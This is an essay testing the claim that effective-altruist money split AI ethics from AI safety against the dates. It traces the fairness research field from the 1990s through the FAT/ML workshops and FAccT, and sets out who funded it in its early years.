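# Did effective-altruist money split AI ethics from AI safety? A test against the dates

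## What does the funding explanation claim, and what can dates prove about it?

AI ethics and AI safety are two fields of research on the harm that artificial intelligence can do. People in AI ethics mostly study systems already in use, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. They ask whether the software discriminates, whether anyone can see how it reaches a result, and who is responsible when it is wrong. People in AI safety mostly study very capable systems, including some that nobody has built yet, and ask how to prevent accidents, misuse, loss of human control and, in the worst case, human extinction.

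In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), who works on the safety side, calls the difference mostly one of emphasis. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe how the two fields also explain harm differently. When a system does damage, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified goal in the machine, while ethics researchers tend to look at long-standing social inequalities that the machine has absorbed and now reproduces at scale.

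Häggström describes how Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, took a year's leave in 2022 to work on safety at the AI company OpenAI. Aaronson had assumed that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, but soon learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström thinks the quip is exaggerated, but truer than he would like. Some critics attribute the hostility to effective-altruist money.

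Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the ways of doing the most good with a given amount of money or a career. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that a group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. EA's members support a range of causes, but many concluded that a catastrophe from advanced AI was the most pressing problem, and donors in the movement began to pay people to work on it.

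Open Philanthropy, the largest of those donors, began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and reported that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion across all causes, from malaria vaccines to housing policy (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It chooses causes by asking how much is at stake, how little philanthropic money a cause already has, and how much additional funding would help.

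In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) object to the names "ethics" and "safety". "Ethics" misleads because effective altruism is itself a position in moral philosophy, so both camps are doing ethics. "Safety" misleads when people reserve it for extinction, since someone harmed by a biased policing system has a safety problem too. They also object to "near-term" and "long-term", because bias will be around for the foreseeable future and a failure to control AI could do serious damage within a decade. They count many more than two camps.

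In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) set out a simple definition on which a project belongs to AI safety whenever it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They observe that safety researchers and organisations often talk in ways that do not fit this definition. Under it, much fairness research is AI safety, so there were never two fields for funding to create. The funding question makes sense only if "safety" is used more narrowly, for accidents, misuse and loss of control in very capable systems. That narrower usage makes it easy to overlook people who worked on both kinds of problem.

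### Three versions of the claim

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru stated the funding explanation most briefly in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), where she wrote, "Research priorities follow the funding". Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the money had created a recruiting funnel that draws scientists and policy people into one ideology and hides other paths from them. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) more cautiously lists financial interests among the causes of the divide and calls it simplistic to treat them as the only one.

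Those remarks support at least three different claims, and a set of dates that sinks one of them can leave another untouched.

The **origin version** holds that EA money brought two separate fields into being. Oddly enough, the funder comes close to endorsing half of it: Coefficient Giving writes that from 2015 it "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety and security. If the origin version is true, the grants have to come first. The founding workshops, institutes and research agendas have to come after them, and EA donors have to be the ones paying. The claim asks a lot on the ethics side in particular, because EA money would have had to call that field into existence as well, if only by provoking it. An ethics field with its own meetings and its own paymasters before the first EA grants would refute the claim as stated. A defender could then fall back on saying that the money created AI safety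 alone, and that claim would need its own check against the years before 2015. (One jump-starts a car that already exists.)

The linguist Emily Bender raised a related difficulty in July 2023, in an essay that OODA Loop carried. Journalists had asked her about the "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics, and she rejected the framing as ahistorical. Anyone who says that money split the field needs evidence that the two were once a single field.

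The **separation version** doesn't need that assumption. It holds that EA money kept apart two fields that would otherwise have mixed, however they began. Metcalf's funnel is the mechanism. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, illustrates the kind of career it produces with an imagined computer science student who worries about the ethical consequences of the technology. The student joins a campus group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, goes to work at a company that builds large language models, and reads the community's web forums in the evenings. If fairness researchers had run the campus group, the same student might have joined them instead.

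If the separation version is true, the fields should have had more contact before the grants than after them. Evidence of contact would include joint papers, shared conferences and people who moved from one field to the other. If contact was rare all along, the claim is harder to test, because it then depends on contact that would have happened without the grants. The next best evidence would be whether the fields mixed more in places the grants never reached. Good data from before the grants are scarce. Roytburg and Miller's count of co-authorships covers 2020 to 2025, but Coefficient Giving says it started in the field in 2015.

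The **hostility version** holds that the two fields already existed and differed, and that EA money made them opponents. If so, the dates should show a period of indifference or politeness, then growth in the grants, then attacks, and the attacks should be connected to the money or what it bought. Open attacks from before the money would refute this version. But if those attacks grew fiercer once the grants were large, the money could still have worsened an existing quarrel.

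Research fields can largely ignore each other with little hostility in print, though people often treat separation and hostility as the same thing. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety and had a language model score how far each one engages with the other field. They class 95.4 percent as disengaged, which in most cases means that the paper says almost nothing about the other field. Only 32 papers try to discredit it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that private funding, along with lobbying and geopolitics, may be a main driver of the confrontations, but that they did not study it.

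The usual explanation for how a grant to one group could make an enemy of another is competition. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument" on the ethics side: attention and money spent on remote catastrophes are lost to people whom AI is harming now. Campos and Schiff also write that contests over public attention and funding bred resentment. Häggström points out that this assumes a fixed pool. A safety grant is a loss to fairness research if the donor would otherwise have funded that research, but not if the donor would otherwise have bought mosquito nets. The extra interest in AI might even bring new money to both fields. Bristow and colleagues report that some on the safety side dispute that there is any imbalance. Funding could still have caused hostility, since people resent losses they merely believe in, but a large safety grant does not by itself prove that anyone in AI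 ethics was harmed.

### What the order of events can settle

Dates can refute a causal claim, because a cause comes before its effect. If the supposed effect came first, the claim is wrong, however much money came later. One well-documented attack from before the grants is therefore stronger evidence against the hostility version than ten attacks from after them are for it.

The right order proves much less, because something else may have caused both the money and its supposed effect. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), both fields took formal shape from the mid-2010s, as AI systems came into practical use. Open Philanthropy turned to AI in the same years, so wider use of the technology could explain both the research and the grants. Shared ideas could also explain both. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents a paper by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres that traces the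 drive towards human-level AI to a family of ideologies that includes effective altruism. If so, a donor and a researcher who have read the same books may both turn to AI risk without either having influenced the other.

The funder's method also makes the dates harder to interpret. An organisation that looks for causes with little funding will tend to arrive while a field is small, and if the field then grows, it will look from the dates as though the money caused the growth. It may have, or the funder may have been good at spotting fields that were about to grow anyway.

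A list of first dates is also not enough because causes can act late, or only above a certain size. Suppose a fund gives $50,000 in its first year and $50 million in its sixth, and a quarrel breaks out in the third. The money came first, so the hostility version passes the test, but $50,000 seems too little to start a quarrel. If the quarrel instead breaks out in the eighth year, the delay might count against the claim, or it might be the time that students on early scholarships needed to reach prominent positions. Either reading is fair as long as the person offering it says in advance how long a delay, and how much money, the claim requires, because almost any dates will fit without those limits.

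Dates also don't show what would have happened without a grant. Campos and Schiff describe a dispute about this within the safety world, over the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI. Critics say that the grant helped OpenAI speed up the development of dangerous technology. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some influence over its attention to safety. Both sides could agree on the grant's date and size and still disagree about its effect.

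The sudden end of a large fund might reveal more than its beginning, because one could check whether the supposed effect faded. The FTX Future Fund, which gave away the money of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed along with his exchange in November 2022. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month. Public alarm about AI rose steeply, and by Campos and Schiff's account Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its grants for AI policy. The loss of one donor was a small part of what had changed, so it would be hard to tell whether it affected relations between the fields in 2023.

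The record of the quarrel is also less complete than the record of the grants. Foundations publish what they give, while people complain about each other in private and in posts they later delete. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that their collection of papers may miss discussions on social media and the safety community's forums. Hostility may have begun before the earliest attack anyone has found, so finding an early attack proves more than failing to find one.

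### Whose money counts

All of this depends on what "EA money" means, and people who argue about it often mean different things. A narrow count includes grants from the movement's own institutions: Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund, and EA Funds, a set of pooled funds for smaller donors. A broad count adds rich individuals who gave to the same recipients, mainly Elon Musk, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel.

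The broad count has some merit, but calling Thiel's gifts from before 2011 effective-altruist money backdates the movement. The money went to many of the same places, and a fairness researcher short of funds had little reason to care which donors called themselves effective altruists. Thiel and Musk also spoke at the movement's conferences, in 2013 and 2015. But Campos and Schiff describe Thiel as the lead donor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI-risk organisation, when he met DeepMind's founders and became the company's first investor. DeepMind was founded in 2010, a year before effective altruism had a name.

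The choice can reverse a result. An AI-risk institute that relied on Thiel's money before Open Philanthropy made any grants in the area is evidence against the origin version on the narrow count, since its work began before EA money arrived, but evidence for it on the broad count. The effect on the hostility version is more mixed. Dating the money earlier leaves fewer attacks that could have come before it, which makes the claim harder to refute, but it also lengthens any period in which the money was flowing and nobody fought about it.

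The broad count also changes the amounts. Open Philanthropy, the main EA funder, had given the field $330 million by 2023, by Campos and Schiff's figures. Musk, Thiel and others pledged about three times that, $1 billion, to OpenAI in 2015. The broad count will therefore tempt anyone whose argument needs large sums at an early date. But an explanation that relies on Musk and Thiel is mostly about the influence of wealthy technologists, and it would need separate evidence to support a claim about effective altruism.

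## When did fairness and AI ethics research become a field?

The origin version of the funding explanation holds only if EA money came before the ethics field, so the test depends largely on what counts as the start of a field. People can study the same problem for years without knowing of each other. A field in the usual sense also has regular meetings, a place to publish, and people employed to do the research. Fairness research acquired these over about two decades, most of them between 2014 and 2018.

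### Work before 2014

The earliest plausible date is the late 1990s, when algorithmic bias became a fully fledged academic subject, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS). Its entry traces the subject's philosophy to Langdon Winner, who wrote in the 1970s that the developers of a technology gain the most from it while people who are already disadvantaged are harmed the most. The entry also includes a 1984 "fairness index" in the field's history, but that index measured how evenly a shared computer system divided its resources among users, which has little to do with discrimination.

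In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published a paper that sorted bias in computer systems by its source. Preexisting bias comes from society, technical bias from the limits of the machine, and emergent bias from using a system in circumstances its designers did not foresee. Software that ranks job applicants could have all three. It might copy the prejudices of past recruiters. Its screen might show only ten names at a time, so that breaking ties alphabetically favours applicants whose surnames come early in the alphabet. And a company might use it in a country whose school certificates the software was not designed to handle.

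"Fully fledged" still seems generous for the 1990s. There was a subject and a vocabulary, but the regular meetings came much later.

In 2011, the computer scientists Dwork, Hardt and colleagues put one part of the problem in mathematical terms in *Fairness Through Awareness*. The paper started from a Wall Street Journal article about a tracking network that sorted website visitors into 66 groups, including one called "White Picket Fences". Capital One used a visitor's group to decide which credit card to show. This risked steering, the illegal practice of guiding minorities towards worse credit.

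Their rule is that people who are similar for the purposes of a decision should get similar treatment. To state it exactly, they let the decision involve chance, so that each person *x* gets a set of probabilities *M(x)* over the possible outcomes. Somebody must also supply a distance *d(x, y)*, which says how much two people differ in the respects that matter. The rule is then:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

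Here *D* is the gap between the two people's probabilities. If there are only two outcomes and we use the simplest measure in the paper, *D* is the difference between their chances of getting the better outcome.

Suppose a bank is deciding whether to show its best card to two visitors, Ana and Ben. They are almost equally creditworthy, and the agreed distance between them is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bank expects to gain 3 dollars if Ana sees the offer and to lose 2 if Ben does. Without the rule, it would always show the card to Ana and never to Ben, for an expected profit of 3 dollars. Under the rule, their chances of seeing the card can differ by at most 0.1, so the bank does best by showing it to Ana every time and to Ben nine times in ten. Its expected profit falls to 3 minus 1.8, or 1.2 dollars. Showing the card to neither of them also satisfies the rule but earns nothing. With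 many customers, the calculation becomes a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

How much the rule protects people depends almost entirely on the distance. If somebody sets it at 0.9 because Ana and Ben live in different neighbourhoods, the bank can go back to showing Ben the card one time in ten, and the rule does very little for him. Dwork and colleagues want the distances to be public, and suggest that a regulator might impose them or a civil rights organisation might propose them. They concede that justifying a distance is one of the hardest parts of the scheme.

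They also explain why they did not rely on a simpler test, statistical parity, which requires each group's share of the good outcomes to match its share of the population. A bank that wanted to avoid minority customers could pass that test by choosing the minority applicants least likely to repay, then use their defaults to justify avoiding minority customers.

The next influential study, Latanya Sweeney's *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), measured how an existing system responded to real names. Sweeney began by searching for her own name, which brought up an ad from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records, that read "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" The company had no arrest record for her. It did have one for a Kristen Sparrow, but searches for that name brought up none of the company's ads.

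To test whether a few odd results reflected a pattern, Sweeney, a Harvard computer scientist, took 63 first names, nearly all from earlier studies of names that parents give mostly to black or mostly to white babies. Advertisers were bidding on exact combinations of first and last name, so she collected the full names of real people with those first names and searched for 2,184 of them on two websites. Names given mainly to black babies, such as DeShawn and Jermaine, brought up advertisements suggesting an arrest in 81 to 86 percent of searches on one site and 92 to 95 percent on the other. Names given mainly to white babies, such as Jill and Geoffrey, did so in 23 to 29 percent of searches on one site and 0 to 60 percent on the other. On the site with more advertising, a black-identifying name was 25 percent more likely than a white-identifying name to bring up an arrest advertisement.

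The study did not settle who was responsible. Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same ad text for groups of last names, regardless of first name. If so, the cause could have been Google's software or the society that used it. The pattern also had exceptions. Dustin, a name given mostly to white babies, brought up arrest ads at least 81 percent of the time.

Even people who cared about this work could easily miss it. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician, left her job at an advertising company in 2011 to study the harm that such models do. In *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog mathbabe, she recalled that as far as she knew, nobody else was thinking about these questions when she left. Dwork and colleagues finished their paper in 2011 too.

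### The Montreal workshop

O'Neil was writing four days after a workshop that had changed her mind. Moritz Hardt, one of Dwork's co-authors, and Solon Barocas held the one-day workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning (FAT/ML) in Montreal on 12 December 2014. It was part of NIPS, a large annual machine learning conference, and the NIPS (2014) workshop book lists it on page 18.

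The immediate prompt was a 90-day review of "big data" that President Obama had ordered at the start of that year. According to *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (Hardt and Barocas, 2014), the reviewers concluded that data-driven decisions could discriminate without anyone intending it, and that opaque software threatened people's autonomy. They recommended that the government acquire more technical expertise to stop discrimination. The organisers wrote, "Our workshop takes up this call". They asked, among other things, how a classifier could stay accurate without reproducing bias, whether there were practical ways to test software for compliance with a policy, and how to define fairness mathematically in a meaningful way.

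O'Neil missed the first two talks because her flights were cancelled, but she described the rest one by one. Michael Tschantz reported an experiment in which he and Anupam Datta set up simulated web users, identical except for gender, and recorded the ads Google showed them. The "men" saw far more ads for coaching to get jobs paying over $200,000. O'Neil wondered how far anyone could trust the result, because Google constantly changes its software and the same experiment might come out differently an hour later.

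Sorelle Friedler presented work with Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian on a problem that deleting race from a data set does not solve. A postcode or some other detail may carry much of the same information. One of their remedies was to rank people within their own group and then compare only the ranks, which O'Neil recognised, approvingly, as a form of affirmative action. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed an encrypted record that would let outsiders verify that an agency had applied the same procedure to everyone. (This guarantees consistency. A consistently applied bad rule would pass.)

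David Robinson and Harlan Yu had come from Washington, where they worked with policy makers and civil rights groups. O'Neil says they had played an important part in the White House review and had helped draft civil rights principles for big data. So the workshop that took up the government's call included some of the people who had helped shape it. None of the talks O'Neil describes dealt with future, superhuman AI.

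Hanna Wallach, a machine learning researcher at Microsoft, spoke about what her field could learn from the social sciences. In Microsoft Research's *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, she summarized her point by saying that computer scientists were enthusiastic about big data, but that for bias and inclusion perhaps they should look at its "granular nature". A large dataset may contain smaller ones in which the average pattern does not hold. A model can therefore be right about most people and wrong about nearly everyone in a small group, and its overall accuracy will not show this.

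Wallach wanted social scientists to work alongside the engineers. O'Neil liked the idea but doubted it would spread, because banks also built important models and she had seen no sign of social scientists there. She was still delighted with the day, because lawyers, computer scientists and policy people were now exchanging ideas on a question she had once thought she was studying alone.

If one has to choose a starting date for the field, the date of this workshop is the best candidate. The research had already begun, but the workshop brought together people who had been doing it separately, and they kept meeting.

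### From a workshop to a public issue

The second workshop took place on 11 July 2015 in Lille, alongside ICML, another big machine learning conference. News of it had already spread somewhat beyond the conference circuit that April, when Podatkovje's *cfp. Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015), a post on a Slovenian data blog, shared the call for papers and remarked that officials might soon hide behind the excuse "the algorithm made me do it".

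FAT/ML's *CALL FOR PAPERS* (2016), for its third workshop, in New York on 18 November 2016, described "a growing community of researchers and practitioners". The community had also grown enough to divide its work between two workshops. The next day, Columbia University hosted a separate one on data and algorithmic transparency. *The workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency* (2016), a post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, explained that people at FAT/ML developed methods for those who build systems, while people at the new workshop would examine existing systems, typically from the outside. The organisers scheduled the new workshop so that participants could attend both.

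The fourth FAT/ML followed in 2017, this time alongside KDD, a data mining conference.

The subject became news between the second and third workshops. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published "Machine Bias", by Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu and Lauren Kirchner. The article was about COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Data & Society's founder, danah boyd, recounted the resulting dispute in the organisation's *Toward Accountability*. ProPublica's reporters found that, among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high risk score. Northpointe replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending whatever a person's race.

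Both statements can be true. Suppose a program marks people in two groups of 100 as high or low risk. In each group, 60 percent of those marked high risk and 20 percent of those marked low risk go on to reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 40 | 30 |
| Marked high risk | 50 | 25 |
| Marked high risk but do not reoffend | 20 | 10 |
| All who do not reoffend | 60 | 70 |
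| Share of these wrongly marked | 33% | 14% |

People who receive the mark are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, which was Northpointe's defence. But among people who would not reoffend, members of group A are more than twice as likely to receive it, which was ProPublica's complaint. As long as the two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program cannot in general meet both standards. The dispute could therefore arise without dishonesty or miscalculation on either side, and boyd concluded that there was no clear definition of legal fairness to settle it.

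That gave researchers something to work on for years. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), a technical paper that takes up the approach of Dwork and colleagues, cites their paper and several later ones on how to define fairness. It also cites "Machine Bias", a newspaper-style investigation published within the previous two years.

In July 2016 the White House and New York University's Information Law Institute held a symposium in New York called AI Now. Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker of Google led it. Crawford had written a newspaper op-ed on AI's existing biases the month before. She and Whittaker deliberately chose both the name and the subject, which was the near-term social and economic effects of AI.

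Crawford and Whittaker turned the symposium into a permanent body, the AI Now Institute, which New York University launched on 15 November 2017. The university described it as the first of its kind, and as the first AI research institute founded and led by women. "First of its kind" is debatable, since boyd's Data & Society already existed in the same city, but AI Now focused specifically on AI and had the backing of six of the university's schools. The American Civil Liberties Union was a partner, and the advisory board included Cynthia Dwork and the head of the legal defence fund of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation.

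NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* lists the institute's first research areas as civil rights, the implications of biased data, safety and infrastructure, and labour and automation. So in 2017 an ethics institute could still describe part of its own work as safety.

AI Now's founders, Whittaker and Crawford, wanted to do more than improve the definition of fairness. *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017), which they co-wrote, argued that understanding AI required looking beyond its technical capabilities to how widening inequality and the concentration of power would shape the technology and be shaped by it. Dwork and colleagues had taken the bank's interest in profit as given and limited what it could do, while AI Now wanted to study institutions like the bank.

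### The conference

In 2017 boyd announced that FAT/ML, which had been a workshop for several years, would give rise to a full conference called FAT*. The asterisk, a programmer's wildcard, stood for anything that might follow. The conference had room for both approaches, with tracks for theory, statistics, systems, user studies and audits, and one for law, policy and social science, which boyd co-chaired. Computer scientists publish in conference proceedings, but scholars in many other disciplines need journal articles, and a journal may refuse a paper that has already appeared elsewhere. The organisers therefore let authors present a paper at FAT* without publishing it there.

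The first FAT* conference took place on 23 and 24 February 2018 at New York University's law school. According to a press release still on ACM FAccT's site, it would have over 450 attendees, 17 peer-reviewed papers and six tutorials. The release mistakenly gives the preceding workshop series "over four years" of activity; the first of the four workshops had been held only about three years earlier. Foundations and technology companies paid for the conference. It sold out, according to the next year's call for papers, and the committee had accepted a quarter of the submissions.

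The papers in the proceedings edited by Friedler and Wilson (2018) give a fair idea of what the field had become. They include studies of discrimination in targeted advertising, of predictive policing software that sends officers back to places where they have already made arrests, and of an algorithm that helps screen calls to a child protection hotline. In the best-known paper, "Gender Shades", Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify faces by gender and found that they performed worst on darker-skinned women.

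The reaction to that paper exposed a disagreement inside the field. In _Critical reflections on FAT* 2018_, Sebastian Benthall reported that Buolamwini and Gebru told the audience with some pride that companies had responded by making their software more accurate. Some in the audience saw this as a victory, but others found it hard to celebrate a better tool for surveillance, including surveillance of the people whose faces it had previously failed to read.

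Benthall complained more broadly that well-meaning people were looking for technical fixes to social and economic problems. He wrote that researchers had by then identified 21 definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible, and he took this as proof that the choice among them was political. Few papers directly criticised the large technology companies; more criticised municipal software. He suggested adding a J, for justice, to the conference's name.

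These were already serious disagreements about methods, companies and power, and they had nothing to do with superintelligent machines. In 2018 people in AI ethics were arguing among themselves about whether half of the programme was worth doing, though people in AI safety sometimes treat the field as if it had a single view (and people in ethics do the same to AI safety). FAT/ML also continued, holding its fifth workshop in Stockholm that July. One topic in its call (FAT/ML, 2018) was whether it was dangerous to turn fairness into a computational problem at all.

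In 2019 the conference moved to Atlanta and became affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists. Its programme chairs were boyd and the computer scientist Jamie Morgenstern. Morgenstern told Georgia Tech that if computer scientists discussed the subject only among themselves, they would "invariably get it wrong". The third meeting, in Barcelona at the end of January 2020, was the first in Europe and had separate selection committees for computer science, for law, and for the social sciences and humanities. In their welcome to the ACM FAT* (2020) programme, that year's chairs already described the conference as the focus for research on the subject.

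The Barcelona meeting was also the last under the old name. The organisers had changed the name in their strategic plan on 25 January, two days before the meeting opened (ACM FAccT, 2019), but did not adopt the new one publicly until after the meeting. Since then it has been the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, or FAccT. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), a review of the conference's own research, calls it the field's flagship venue.

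It has grown steeply since. ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2025 Review Process* (2025) gives the figures for 2024 and 2025, and its *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026) gives those for 2026. The number of submissions for 2018 is inferred from the number of papers and the acceptance rate, and the number of accepted papers for 2024 is inferred in a similar way.

| Year | Submissions | Accepted papers | Acceptance rate |
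|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 70 | 17 | 25% |
| 2024 | 725 | about 175 | 24.1% |
| 2025 | 812 | 218 | 26.8% |
| 2026 | 985 | 325 | 33% |

Submissions have risen about fourteenfold in eight years. Some of the increase must come from the growth of AI research in general, and some from a deliberate widening of scope. The programme chairs of 2025 and 2026 both spoke of a "big tent" for work on "responsible, safe, ethical, and trustworthy computing". Evaluation was the main subject of 115 of the 325 papers in 2026, the largest group. The conference met that June in Montreal, where the first workshop had been held.

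### Which steps came before the grants

Open Philanthropy says it started work on AI in 2015. By then, Friedman and Nissenbaum's paper was almost twenty years old. Dwork and colleagues had published their rule, Sweeney had published her test of Google's advertisements, the White House had completed its review, and Hardt and Barocas had held the Montreal workshop. The Lille workshop also took place in 2015, but its call for papers was circulating by April, and the organisers were repeating an existing event. "Machine Bias", the AI Now symposium and institute, and the FAT* conference all came later.

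The growth in fairness research after 2015 looks much more like the same group getting bigger than like a response to somebody else's money. Many of the people at the first FAT* conference had been involved earlier. Barocas was general chair, Friedler co-chaired the programme committee, and Kroll and Venkatasubramanian handled the press. Sweeney gave a keynote address. Dwork had a paper in the proceedings, as did Datta and Tschantz, who were still studying discrimination in online advertising. A defender of the origin version might reply that a one-day workshop is too little to be a field, and that the field's institutions grew up only once effective altruists were paying for work on AI risk. The dates allow for that, but the continuity in people makes it unlikely that the money prompted the growth.

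If Peter Thiel's early gifts count as EA money, then some EA money came before Dwork's and Sweeney's papers, though not before Friedman and Nissenbaum's. But one would still have to explain how donations to a small institute for AI risk led researchers to study credit card offers and arrest notices. Dwork and colleagues took the credit card example from the Wall Street Journal, and Sweeney found the arrest notices by searching for her own name.

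## Who paid for fairness and AI ethics research in its first years?

Universities and technology companies paid for much of the early fairness research through ordinary salaries. Harvard employed Latanya Sweeney, for example, and Microsoft Research employed Hanna Wallach and danah boyd. No published total exists for this spending, and one would be hard to calculate because a professor who writes one fairness paper a year also teaches and does other research.

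Companies also gave money to university researchers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) examined the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. It found 49 who had published at least one paper on the ethics of AI since 2015. Sixteen of them gave too little information about their funding to judge. Nineteen of the other 33 (58 percent) had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company.

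Abdalla and Abdalla compare this with the way tobacco companies once paid scientists to look for other causes of lung cancer, though they concede they cannot show that the technology companies meant to steer anyone. But in their own data, among professors working on any kind of AI, 48 of the 83 with known funding had received company money, which is also 58 percent. The technology companies were probably supporting AI research in general, and some of the recipients also wrote about ethics.

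### The first foundation grants

Philanthropic money is easier to date, and it first appears clearly at boyd's institute, Data & Society. Microsoft provided the gift that started the institute in 2013 and made its last grant in 2017, according to Data & Society's *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023). The institute's *Funder List* shows twelve other funders for 2014, including the Ford, MacArthur, Knight and Gates foundations, the Open Society Foundations and the US government's National Science Foundation.

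The list gives no amounts, but other records give some. In January 2015, Inside Philanthropy's *A New Think Tank on Data and Society* described two grants from MacArthur, one of $400,000 for a project on "intelligent systems", meaning software that makes decisions in place of people, and one of $875,000 for work on education. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists a grant of $299,840 from the National Science Foundation, starting in April 2014. The Ford Foundation gave $50,000 that July so that civil rights leaders and technologists could consider how new uses of data affected policing, jobs, housing and credit, and it approved another $100,000 in November. The Sloan Foundation added $49,975 in 2015, partly to find out how computer scientists deal with privacy and ethics.

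These grants come to about $1.8 million, or $900,000 without the education project. The real sum was larger, because this total leaves out Microsoft's gifts and most of the foundations' grants. The field therefore had philanthropic money of its own by 2014, although few of the donors would have said then that they were funding "AI ethics", since the usual phrase was still "big data". The Montreal workshop grew out of the same debate about big data, and the civil rights project that Ford paid for dealt with many of the same issues.

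### The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund

The first large sum came on 10 January 2017, when five donors announced the $27 million Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, each committed $10 million (Omidyar Network, 2017). The Knight Foundation, which mainly supports journalism and the arts, committed $5 million. The Hewlett Foundation and the investor James Pallotta each committed $1 million.

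The donors wanted social scientists, philosophers, lawyers and religious leaders to have a say in how engineers developed AI. Hoffman worried about decisions in criminal justice, health care and education that rested on data and code few people could inspect. Joi Ito, who directed the MIT Media Lab, asked how to keep machines from amplifying human biases. Nobody in the announcement mentioned superintelligence or extinction.

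The fund made its first awards, totalling $7.6 million, in July 2017. MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects* reports that $5.9 million went to two institutions, the Media Lab itself and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, for work on the quality of news and information, criminal justice and self-driving vehicles. Both also had places on the board that distributed the money, alongside Hoffman, Omidyar Network and Knight, so more than three-quarters of the first round went to organisations that had helped to award it. The donors had openly named the two as "anchor institutions" from the beginning, but the arrangement left only $1.7 million for everyone else.

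Seven other groups shared $1.7 million, or about $240,000 each on average. AI Now received its share four months before New York University formally launched it as an institute. It planned to study bias, data collection and health care. Data & Society planned to study the human workers behind supposedly automatic systems. The FAT/ML workshop series got money for a research conference on technical ways to ensure fairness, accountability and transparency.

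Two of the grants concerned a new European data protection law, due to take effect the following year, which had raised the question of whether a company must be able to explain an automated decision. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge would bring lawyers and engineers together to work on the question, and the digital rights group Access Now would help regulators write practical guidelines. The last two recipients were in Hong Kong and Rio de Janeiro.

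After this round, $19.4 million of the original commitments remained. Data & Society still listed the fund among its supporters in 2024, seven years after the announcement.

### Who sponsored the conference?

ACM FAccT's press release for the first FAT* conference, in February 2018, lists five funders: the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, the MacArthur Foundation, Google, Facebook Research and H2O.ai, a machine learning company. By Abdalla and Abdalla's count, Google sponsored all of the first three conferences, and Microsoft and Facebook sponsored two each.

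The organisers knew that taking company money could look bad. FAccT's *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support*, which dates from the 2019 conference, barred sponsors from any say over papers, speakers or prizes, and put all company money into a general fund. A sponsor that paid $75,000 got its logo displayed during one lunch, eight free registrations, and the contact details of attendees who agreed to share them.

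These rules limited what a sponsor could do but did not exclude any company. Whether to exclude one became a pressing question after Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020, following a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while the company says she resigned. In February 2021 Google fired Margaret Mitchell, another senior member of its ethical AI team, for what it called breaches of its conduct and security rules. Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit* reported that FAccT's executive committee had paused Google's sponsorship.

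Under FAccT's *Sponsorship Benefits* for 2022, the conference's steering committee would vote on every new sponsor, and on a returning one if at least two members objected. The committee rejected Google and Meta but accepted $75,000 from DeepMind, which belonged to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

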